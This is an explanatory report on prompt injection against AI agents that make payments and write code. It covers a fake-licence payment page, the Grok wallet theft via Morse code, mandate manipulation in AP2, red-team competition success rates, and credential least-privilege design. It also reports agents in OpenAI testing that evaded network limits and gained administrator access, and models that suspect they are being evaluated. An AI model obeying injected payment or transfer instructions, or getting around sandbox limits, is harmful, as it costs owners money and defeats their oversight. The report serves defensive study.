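Criminals have already published web pages designed to make agents pay. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that the security company analysed in July 2026. The site poses as documentation for a Python library called requests-secure-v2. Its operator filled the page with search terms about installation problems, so a coding agent searching for help with an error might find it.

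Off-screen text on the page instructs the agent to fix the error by buying a $3 developer licence. The same offer appears in the page's structured data, labelled facts meant for search engines, which some agents may give more weight than ordinary text. The agent can pay through a Stripe checkout link or by sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page displays a fake key. The site requests the same fee from human visitors, so it also works as an ordinary scam. Zscaler traced it to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site.

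Zscaler tested whether 26 models would pay when each ran as an agent that could browse the web and make payments. The agent ran in a sandbox with no real funds and no spending limit, and its instructions told it to work independently and choose its own tools. Four models paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct.

That is 15% of the models, but it doesn't mean that 15% of visiting agents would pay. Developers use some models far more than others, and Zscaler doesn't report a success rate for each model. Many real agents also have a spending limit or no payment tool.

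There is no proof that an agent outside the laboratory has paid this fee. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none was for the small amount the site requests. Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier scams. Card payments through the Stripe link would not appear in that wallet, so its records can't rule them out.

### Spending caps and recipient lists

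Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the limits that people set for their agents. Such small sums can still add up. Suppose that 10,000 agents visit the page, 1% of them obey, and each of those pays $3:

10,000 × 0.01 × $3 = $300

A spending cap limits what each owner can lose, but an attacker can earn more by attracting more agents. In a hypothetical case, an attacker's page charges 100 owners' agents $3 each and collects $300. If each owner has set a cap of $20, none of the caps blocks a payment. The page could even charge the same agent six times before a seventh payment exceeded the cap. The same reasoning holds for any price below the cap.

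A lower spending cap helps only until the attacker lowers the price, and it also blocks genuine purchases. An individual owner can't see the pattern, because a single $3 charge for a software licence looks normal. A payment company can more easily notice that 100 unconnected buyers have paid the same new seller.

A list of permitted recipients blocks the payment whatever the amount. The seller of the fake licence is not on the owner's list, so the payment fails even if the model follows every instruction on the page. This rule barely restricts a coding agent, which may need to pay only a cloud provider and one or two data services. It restricts a shopping agent more, because finding new sellers is part of the job.

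A payment allowlist has to identify the account that receives the money. The fake library used a genuine Stripe checkout page, so a rule that permits payments on Stripe's website would have allowed the payment. Firewalls that permit all of GitHub have the same weakness.

Somebody also has to decide which sellers belong on the list, and the fake documentation might convince a person too. It is safer to get a seller's details from a source the owner already knows than from the page that asks for payment. Zscaler's test of another site, which imitated the cryptocurrency portfolio tracker DeBank, supports this. Two of the 26 models accepted the site as genuine in some conditions, but all of them rejected it when they had the official site for comparison.

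A cap or a list protects the owner only if the agent cannot reach the channel through which someone approves changes to it.

### The theft from Grok's wallet

On 4 May 2026 an attacker took cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers posts on the social network X. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000, ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* at $175,000, and the AI Incident Database at about $200,000. All three reports describe the same theft, in which the attacker used a message in Morse code to move DRB tokens. The OECD and the database both put the number of tokens at 3 billion.

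Grok's wallet came from Bankr, a service whose bot, Bankrbot, carries out cryptocurrency transactions that users request in posts on X. According to a post described in CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok replies to strangers on X, so anyone who could get it to post a transaction request could spend from its wallet.

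The attacker first gave the wallet a Bankr membership token, which allowed it to make more kinds of transfers. The attacker then asked Grok to translate the Morse code and pass the result to Bankrbot. Grok's translation was an order to transfer the tokens, and Bankrbot carried it out as if the wallet's owner had given it.

Bankrbot accepted a chatbot's translation of Morse code as permission to spend, so the attacker moved funds without stealing the wallet's private key. This was a more serious failure than the translation itself, which is a reasonable thing to ask of a chatbot. Prompt-to-script injection in GitHub workflows exploits the same flaw. The membership token made the problem worse because a stranger could increase the wallet's powers by sending it the token as a gift, though CryptoSlate considers the token only part of the explanation.

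A cap would have reduced the loss, and a list of approved recipients would have blocked the transfer to a stranger. Instead, recovery depended on the attacker's cooperation. ThreatCluster reports that the attacker returned 80% of the money after being identified and contacted, while an article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC says that all of it went back to Grok's wallet.

### Signed mandates

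A merchant that sells to an agent wants proof that a person authorised the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first released in 2025, provides this through mandates. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analyse version 0.2, released in April 2026. When the user is present, a purchase works roughly like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
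2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the checkout changes.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows the user what the mandates contain. If the user approves, the user's key or that of a trusted provider signs them.
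4. The company that stores the user's payment details verifies the payment mandate and issues a token limited to this purchase.
5. The merchant verifies the checkout mandate and has its payment processor collect the money.

If an attacker changes the price after the user approves, or attaches the payment mandate to a different cart, the hashes no longer match and the payment fails.

Version 0.2 also lets an agent buy things after the user has left. The user approves an open mandate that sets limits, and the agent later signs a closed mandate for a specific purchase:

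| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The final cart and payment | Limits, such as a price range and permitted merchants |
| Whose key signs the final purchase | The user's or a trusted provider's | The agent's |
| What the other companies can verify | The purchase is the one the user approved | The purchase is within the approved limits |

An open mandate is a signed spending cap and recipient list that companies other than the agent's operator enforce. But *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which proposes a test of merchants' readiness for agents, notes that signed mandates don't show whether the cart matched the person's request and work only where a merchant has adopted them. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they had to build their own.

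### Influencing the choice before the signature

An agent reads product descriptions, prices and terms before anyone signs a mandate, and sellers write much of that text. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026) tested whether a seller could use this text to change the agent's choice. They built a shopping system on AP2's first version, with every agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes.

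With ordinary product descriptions, the agent ranked suitable products first in all ten trials, with minor instability in one trial. When one product's description contained a hidden instruction, the agent put that product first in all ten trials. In six of these, the ranking clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand. The mandates were still cryptographically valid, because the seller had influenced the choice before the system created them.

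The test covered one request and one older model, and it measured the ranking rather than completed purchases. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, by the Wilson interval used for the GitInject results. In this version the user approves the cart and might notice the wrong brand, but is less likely to notice if the promoted shoes are plausible but worse or more expensive than others the agent found.

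In another test, a dishonest user asked the system for someone else's payment details. The agent responsible for stored credentials revealed the details in two of ten trials because it accepted the user's claimed identity without verifying it. Signatures on mandates don't address this problem. The program that stores the credentials should check the user's identity in ordinary code.

When the user is absent, the merchant can try to influence the limits on the agent's payment. Aviv and colleagues demonstrate this with a user who wants one camera for at most $50. The merchant states in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. Its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and does not name the recipient of the money. The shopping agent uses this information to prepare an open mandate with a maximum of $80 and no restriction on the recipient.

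A second agent is supposed to compare the mandate with the user's request, but a recent change to its prompt allows exceptions when circumstances seem to justify them, and it accepts the merchant's explanation. The approval screen shows the $80 maximum but describes it as headroom for the checkout. The user sees no warning and approves. Later the merchant offers the same camera for $80, and the agent signs.

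Every signature in this purchase is valid, and the price is within the limit the user approved. If the user complained, the merchant could produce a signed mandate for up to $80. The merchant would also have a reasonable argument, since the screen showed the higher figure.

The attack needs a dishonest merchant, a weakened checking agent and a user who doesn't question what's on the screen. Aviv and colleagues showed that it works on their test system but did not measure how often models or people would fall for it. Ordinary code can prevent it fairly easily. The code can compare the maximum in the mandate with the user's $50 limit, and require the user's explicit agreement to continue if the maximum is higher or the recipient is missing. The merchant's text could then still mention a fee but not raise the limit.

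A mandate may name only an online marketplace, even though a seller on it sets the price and ships the goods. A user who permits payments to the marketplace therefore permits payments to every seller on it, including one who plants prompt injections in product descriptions.

### When a wallet's signature allows more than the mandate

When an agent pays by card, the company that issued the payment token checks the merchant, amount and expiry date before any money moves. Agents can also pay with stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens meant to keep a fixed value, such as one dollar for USDC. The only check on a stablecoin payment comes from the token's contract, a program on the blockchain that has no access to the mandate and enforces only what the wallet signed. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the mandate and what the wallet signed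 the "authority gap".

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (November 2026) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to buy a coffee subscription for at most $25 in USDC by Friday. The wallet receives a request to sign a "permit" that lists the merchant's address, exactly 25 USDC and a Friday deadline. All the details match the person's instructions.

A permit only creates an allowance, which lets the merchant move 25 USDC out of the wallet later and send it to any address. The Friday deadline applies only to submitting the permit. The allowance has no end date, so a thief who steals the merchant's key a month later could use it.

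To see whether common checks catch such problems, the researchers generated 2,130 things a wallet might sign. Of these, 1,680 allowed at least one transfer that the mandate prohibited:

| Check | Dangerous requests it accepted, out of 1,680 |
|---|---|
| Comparing the displayed details and expiry date, plus a list of permitted addresses | 265 |
| Simulating the payment | 840 |
| Simulating the payment and looking for leftover allowances | 630 |
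| Closure, the researchers' own checker | 0 |

The researchers deliberately included many faulty requests, so these numbers don't measure how often real wallets sign something dangerous. The results still reveal a weakness in recipient lists. In the coffee example, the permit passes the check because it names an approved merchant, but the merchant can then send the money to an address not on the list. A cryptocurrency wallet's list has to cover every address where the signed request could send money.

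Comparing a payment with the seller's own terms is also weak protection. In x402, a protocol from Coinbase for paying websites, a service called a facilitator checks each payment against requirements that the merchant supplies. Where this check applied, it accepted 690 of 780 dangerous requests when the merchant had written the requirements, but only 120 when the requirements came from the user's mandate. (The protocol has other flaws that are not prompt injection, some of which Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, describe.)

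Closure works out every transfer a signature could allow and refuses to sign if any of them breaks the mandate. It also accepted all 450 safe requests in the test. A perfect score is less surprising because the researchers wrote both the checker and the main set of attacks. However, they added automated tests that didn't depend on that set.

The most common x402 payments are safer than a permit, because the signature fixes the recipient, the amount and the expiry date. *Signed but Unbound* examined 26,653 USDC authorisations on Base, Coinbase's blockchain network, and found that anyone who obtained the signature could have submitted 98.7% of them. Whoever submits a payment can't redirect or increase it, but a merchant may count it towards a different order with the same price if the signature doesn't identify the order.

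A payment can be tied to one order and one facilitator. When a separate facilitator submits the payment to an ordinary merchant wallet, tying it this way requires an extra contract that receives the money and forwards it. The buyer's wallet then shows that contract as the recipient instead of the merchant, so an owner who checks recipients needs software that can identify the merchant behind it.

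Neither Closure nor the extra contract can detect whether the mandate reflects what the user wanted. In the camera example, the mandate already permits $80, so Closure would accept an $80 payment to the dishonest merchant. *Signed but Unbound* treats manipulation before the signature as a separate problem.

An owner can limit the loss from a bad mandate or signature by giving the agent its own wallet with a small balance. But an old allowance may remain active until the owner cancels it, so it can also apply to money added later. Before refilling the wallet, the owner should cancel any active allowances or move the agent to a new wallet.

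## How often current models obey injected instructions

Permissions limit what a coding agent can reach, but within those limits the owner depends largely on the model to ignore planted instructions. Several tests measure how often models obey them. The tests differ in how the attackers worked, how many attempts they had and what counted as success, so their rates are not directly comparable.

### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

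In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan held a red-teaming competition in which members of the public tried to make AI agents do harm. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. The competition site hid the models' names so that their reputations would not affect which ones people attacked.

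Of the 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding agents, 18 involved agents with other tools such as email or shopping, and eight involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. Some coding agents worked in a copy of a real open-source project. The attacker could write one piece of text that an outsider might control, such as a code comment or a pull request description. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. Ordinary code checked whether the agent took the action, and a language model judged whether the answer revealed it.

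Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Across all models, attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.51% of the time, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 4.82% for other tools. The researchers suggest that their coding scenarios may have resembled the material developers use in safety training.

Unusually, the attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

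In another respect, the rates understate how often agents obey, because an attempt usually counted as a failure if the agent took the harmful action but revealed the attack in its answer. Such an attempt may still be enough for an attacker who wants to steal a key or a refund. Only about 24% of the cases in which Opus 4.5 took the action counted as successes, so it obeyed roughly four times as often as the 0.5% rate suggests.

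The average also combines scenarios with very different results. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The researchers chose harmful actions close to the agent's task, and permissions do little to prevent such actions. For instance, an agent asked to fix a bug might insert a backdoor, a hidden way into the program.

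### Results for newer models

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Developers now test new models on attacks collected in earlier rounds and publish the results in system cards, the test reports that accompany a model.

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

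The rates for Astra and Opus 5 are not directly comparable, so they don't show that Astra is four times as vulnerable. The comparison that Schneier quotes gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI gives the same model 27.0%, so the attacks or the model's settings must have differed. OpenAI's set contained 1,810 attacks that people had written in earlier rounds, so nobody was adapting them to Astra.

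OpenAI also ran its own automated attacks, and the share that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. But the test came from the project behind GPT-Red, an automated attacker that had helped train Astra, so the Gray Swan result is probably a better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

Anthropic's results vary widely with the setting:

- **Coding:** Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards, according to VentureBeat. In a later test with adaptive attackers and 200 attempts per scenario, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives a rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The newer models may have faced stronger attacks.
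- **Graphical interface:** One attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.
- **Browser:** VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 scenarios.

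No attack worked in the 129 browser scenarios. This is an impressive result, but by the Wilson interval used for GitInject, attacks could still work in up to 2.9% of similar scenarios.

Gray Swan began publishing an independent comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rates, 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models were close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google had made the most vulnerable model in the first competition, so a vendor's old results are a poor guide to how its new models will do.

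Models that companies can download and run themselves generally did worse. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that chooses one of these models to save money or keep its code private may need to restrict it much more tightly.

Test results may also make a model look safer than it is if the model recognises the test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

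How often injections succeed also depends on the route and the task. GitInject's attacks usually failed when placed in a pull request's description but often worked in an instruction file. Four of the 26 models that Zscaler tested paid for a fake software licence. Gray Swan's latest bug bounty, which Reflection is co-sponsoring, targets the harnesses that customers use.

### One attempt and many attempts

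Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others turn out. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each injection attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be under 0.026%, or about one in 3,900.

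Real results don't follow the formula exactly. The table applies it to the Opus results above and to older figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which come from a Gray Swan test with especially strong attacks:

| Model and test | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
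| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower mainly because p is an average over easy and hard cases. If attacks work half the time in one scenario out of ten and never work in the other nine, the average success rate for one attempt is 5%, and the formula gives a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But with 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker would almost certainly succeed in the weak one and fail in the other nine, so the measured rate would be 10%. The average understates the risk for an agent that resembles the weak scenario.

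Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn what works. In the competition, successes against several models came faster for a while, possibly because participants were reusing an effective strategy. One template, which presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, produced 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

An attack that has worked once is far more likely to succeed than a new one. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 44 attacks in this test that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models.

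An attacker can therefore test injections on a private copy, as Khan did with Cline's repository, and use only text that has already worked. The owner might see just one attempt, with roughly an even chance of success, so watching the logs for repeated failures would give no warning.

An attacker who targets many agents at once, as with the fake software licence, doesn't need to attack any of them more than once. The expected number of successes is then the same whether or not the outcomes are independent.

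### How far to rely on the model

The argument for relying mainly on the model is that these rates have fallen quickly. Developers train models against automated attackers and add classifiers, separate models that screen for attacks. If an attack succeeds once in several hundred attempts, an owner might manage the remaining risk much as a shop manages card fraud, by watching for losses and limiting their size.

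Training a model to resist injected instructions also helps against attacks that permissions can't prevent. Without any special access, a reviewing agent can approve a flawed change and a coding agent can write a backdoor. Training makes these attacks less likely to succeed without requiring each owner to work out a policy, and it doesn't block legitimate work unless the model becomes too suspicious.

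*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component. It argues that the software around an agent should not assume the model will behave well, just as an operating system does not assume that a program will. A separate program, called a reference monitor, would check every requested action against an explicit policy and block any action the policy forbids.

The paper gives two reasons why the model should not be the only safeguard. The meaning of an instruction depends on context, so a model's reading of it is an unreliable basis for granting permission. A model's behaviour can also vary between runs or after a small change in the input. The paper adds that attackers repeatedly got past model-based defences for image recognition years before language-model agents existed.

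It also says that attackers still appear to succeed without much more effort. A fixed number of attempts now succeeds far less often against the newest models, which makes that claim harder to accept, but many of the lowest attack success rates come from tests with fixed sets of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapted to published defences could bypass them, and Dziemian and colleagues note that some of those defences had reported attack success rates of 0%.

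A further advantage of explicit rules is that tightening them doesn't reopen old gaps. If an owner removes an action from the permitted set and the enforcement works, everything the rules already blocked stays blocked. Retraining a model offers no such assurance. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI saw weaker resistance to jailbreaks and adjusted the model in response. (A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to get past a model's refusals, so this isn't a measurement of indirect injection.)

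Restrictions can also fail, as in a serious case the paper discusses. During OpenAI's internal training and testing, agents with some of their usual safeguards turned off got around network limits through a shared service for downloading software packages. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker had directed them. The paper attributes the failure to incomplete restrictions, since the shared service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf. That diagnosis is fair, but the case also shows how hard it is to find every indirect route before a capable agent does.

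The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that model defences can stop many attacks and reduce the burden on other controls. Dziemian's co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which all train models to resist injection, and their paper also calls for system-wide defences. In PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, even a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker counts as a meaningful risk.

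People still disagree about which actions an owner can safely leave to the model's judgement. The harm that one successful injection could do is a better guide than the average rate at which the model obeys them. If the small shop's agent writes a bad change on a separate branch, the developer can still reject it, so a model that rarely obeys injections may be good enough for that job. Giving the agent a live refund key is riskier, because a stranger can keep opening issues and needs only one injection to work.

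## Limiting what each credential allows

An owner who can't be sure that a model will ignore planted instructions can still limit what those instructions achieve. To apply least privilege to a particular agent, the owner can write down four things:

1. The actions the agent must take, such as reading an issue or adding a label.
2. The resources it must act on, such as one repository.
3. How long the work takes.
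4. Who may receive data or money from the agent.

The owner then compares this list with what the agent's credentials grant and removes the difference.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) compares the set of operations the task needs, T, with the set the credentials allow, A. The credentials are sufficient if T ⊆ A, meaning that everything in T is also in A. The excess is A \ T, the operations in A but not in T. An injected agent can use all of A, and the owner can't remove T without stopping the work, so the owner can cut only the excess.

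Credentials rarely restrict recipients. The owner usually has to do that separately, with a network allowlist or a list of approved payees.

### An agent that labels issues

Suppose the small shop wants an agent to label each new issue in its public repository. The agent has to read the issue and add a label, which takes about a minute and involves only that repository. The model's provider receives the issue's text, the public sees the label, and nobody else needs to receive anything.

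By default, Anthropic's Claude Code action has read and write access to a repository's code, issues, pull requests, discussions and workflow files, according to The Hacker News. That may suit an agent that also fixes bugs, but a labelling agent needs very little of it. The shop can remove the excess in stages:

| What the shop removes | What the attacker loses | What an injected agent can still do |
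|---|---|---|
| Write access to code and workflow files | Backdoors, and pipelines that collect the project's secrets | Post misleading reviews, edit issues and discussions |
| Access to pull requests and discussions | False reviews and posts there | Edit, close or comment on any issue |
| The ability to request an exchangeable identity | A way to regain write access to the code | The same as before |
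| Shell, file and web tools | Keys in the job's environment, and connections to outside addresses | Misuse its remaining GitHub tools on any issue |
| Direct write access to issues | Comments that leak data, and changes to other issues | Suggest the wrong label for the new issue |

The shop has to remove write access to both code and workflow files, because an existing workflow may run a test script from the repository. An attacker who can edit that script may obtain the workflow's secrets without changing the workflow file.

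The third cut is easy to miss because the identity doesn't look like a permission to change anything. But in the attack RyotaK demonstrated, a job that only sorted issues could exchange its identity for a token with write access to the code. The set A therefore has to include whatever the agent can obtain with its starting credentials. For jobs that read untrusted text, The Hacker News recommends supplying no secrets except the model's API key and the job's GitHub token.

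A GitHub token alone can't limit the agent to applying labels, because permission to write to issues also covers comments and edits. The shop can instead use the two-job design described earlier, in which the model has no tools and a short script applies the label.

Claude Code's own permission rules are a weaker way to limit access. RyotaK says he has reported about 50 ways to bypass them and run commands. GitHub checks the token's permissions on every request, so bypassing Claude Code's rules doesn't give the token any more permissions.

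### Fine-grained tokens

A developer can limit a fine-grained GitHub token to certain repositories, choose the access it gives to each kind of content, and set an expiry date. An agent hijacked by prompt injection can still do anything the token allows, any number of times.

The token's limits stay the same when the agent's tools change. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) counted more than 90 tools in GitHub's official server and found that almost all MCP hosts enable new tools automatically. If an update added a tool for deleting repositories, agents would gain it without their users' approval. GitHub would still reject the deletion if the token didn't permit it.

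### OAuth scopes in MCP

Remote MCP servers can use OAuth, in which a user approves named permissions called scopes, such as `files:read`. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, describes the process:

1. The client contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and should name the scopes it requires.
2. The client finds the authorization server, which issues the tokens, and opens its approval page in the user's browser.
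3. The user approves, and the client receives an access token for that MCP server.
4. The client sends the token with every request. The server checks that the token was meant for it and covers the operation.

An MCP server must reject tokens meant for other servers, so a thief can't use one server's token at another. However, the MCP specification only recommends that servers name the scopes they require. If a server doesn't, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the scopes needed for basic functions, but the server's operator decides what to include.

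An agent may later attempt something its token doesn't cover. The server then names the missing scope, and the client asks the user to approve a new token. This is called step-up authorization. The client requests the old scopes together with the new one, so that it doesn't lose permissions it may need for other work. If S₀ is the original set of scopes and each step-up adds another set, the token eventually covers:

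S₀ ∪ S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ

For example, an agent might start with permission to read issues, then gain permission to comment and to merge code. If it later reads a malicious issue, the attacker can exploit all three permissions, even if the agent needed to merge only once.

WorkOS describes an agent that deletes a production database with a scope the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid, and MCP gives the server no standard way to require a person to confirm the request. The user can reduce this risk by reconnecting with fewer scopes before starting a different task, if the server offers narrow ones.

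### Short-lived tokens from a job's identity

As in trusted publishing, a pipeline job can use OIDC to get a temporary token from an outside service, so the owner doesn't have to store a long-lived key. The service issues the token if GitHub's signed statement about the job matches a rule the owner set.

The rule has to specify which workflow may request a token and what the token allows. If the rule accepts every workflow in the repository, the labelling job could obtain a token intended for the release job.

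An injected agent can do whatever the token allows until the token expires, and it may be able to request another while the job runs. A few minutes can be enough to do damage, as in the PocketOS deletion and the attack on TanStack.

### Keeping the secret outside the agent's process

A credential broker goes further and never gives the agent the key. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe one made by their company, Corvic AI. The agent selects a stored connection by name, and its code sends a request without a key. The broker, which runs outside the agent's sandbox, adds the key if the request is going to the address recorded for that connection, and the service receives an ordinary authenticated request.

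The broker passed all 16 of the researchers' checks. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code that sent it had no key. The researchers found no key in the environment variables or in 12 common file locations, and no key reached three websites that repeat back whatever they receive.

This is a company's small test of its own product. The researchers didn't attempt prompt injection or test whether an approved address might redirect a request elsewhere. They reported that one connection failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request, but the failure exposed nothing.

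An injected agent can misuse a key without seeing it. If the key allows repository deletion, the agent can send the deletion request and the broker will authenticate it. Kenney and colleagues scored several risks by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. With the broker, the score for someone finding a credential in the running agent fell from 20 to 4, while the score for a connection with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but the broker does help much more with exposed credentials than with excessive privileges.

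### Preventing theft and limiting misuse

The measures above protect against different things:

| Measure | If an attacker tries to steal the credential | If an injected agent misuses it during the session |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | The agent has no key to reveal | No protection within the key's permissions |
| Short-lived token | The thief has to act before it expires | No protection until it expires |
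| Token for one server | The thief can use it only at that server | No protection within its scopes |
| Narrower permissions | The thief gains less | The agent can do less |

Only limiting what a credential allows can stop an injected agent from misusing it during the session. The agent can still misuse a credential that is hidden from it or set to expire. An attacker would usually prefer five minutes of write access to the shop's code over a month of permission to label its issues.

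Tokens that work only for a particular client have the same limitation. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, says that Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) can prevent many token thefts from causing harm. The client has to prove that it holds a matching cryptographic key, so a copied token doesn't work by itself. But an injected agent makes its requests through the genuine client, which can supply the proof.

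Protection against theft is still worth having, because a stolen long-lived key can remain useful long after the agent has stopped.

### A separate identity for each agent

Many agents use their users' own accounts. Investigators then can't reliably tell from the logs whether the agent or the user took an action, and cancelling the shared credential locks out both. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it.

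The shop could give its triage agent a separate GitHub identity. The developer could then look up everything the agent had done, set an alert for actions it should never take, and cancel its access without interrupting anyone else's work. The agent could also have fewer permissions than the developer. If the developer copied all their own permissions to the new account, an injection could do as much damage as before.

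A log that correctly names the agent can still mislead an investigator. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then has the agent alter contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing its job, which delays detection. The agencies therefore recommend also recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. With such a record, the shop could trace an unexpected edit back to the issue the agent had just read.

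Some MCP servers weaken the protection gained by giving each agent its own identity. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that many servers check authorization once and store the result without linking it to the caller. A second agent that can reach the server might then use access that the user approved only for the first.

### Government guidance

The six agencies' guidance, published in May 2026, applies least privilege to the resources an agent can access, the operations it can perform and how long its access lasts. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, and authorization checks on each request instead of only when the agent starts. They also say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". By that standard, an organisation shouldn't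 give a coding agent a live payment key or a powerful role in a production cloud account.

NIST is still developing its advice on agents. In a February concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asked how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a November talk, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the comments and is still taking feedback, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* explains. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) The centre plans a practice guide but has not announced its release.

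NIST is also adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI. In October, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed the versions for single agents and groups of agents as proposals. Meanwhile, organisations can use established standards such as OAuth, which NIST considers a sound starting point.

### Measurements of excess authority

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers through internet search engines for connected devices:

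| How callers identify themselves | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| They don't have to | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 29.00% |

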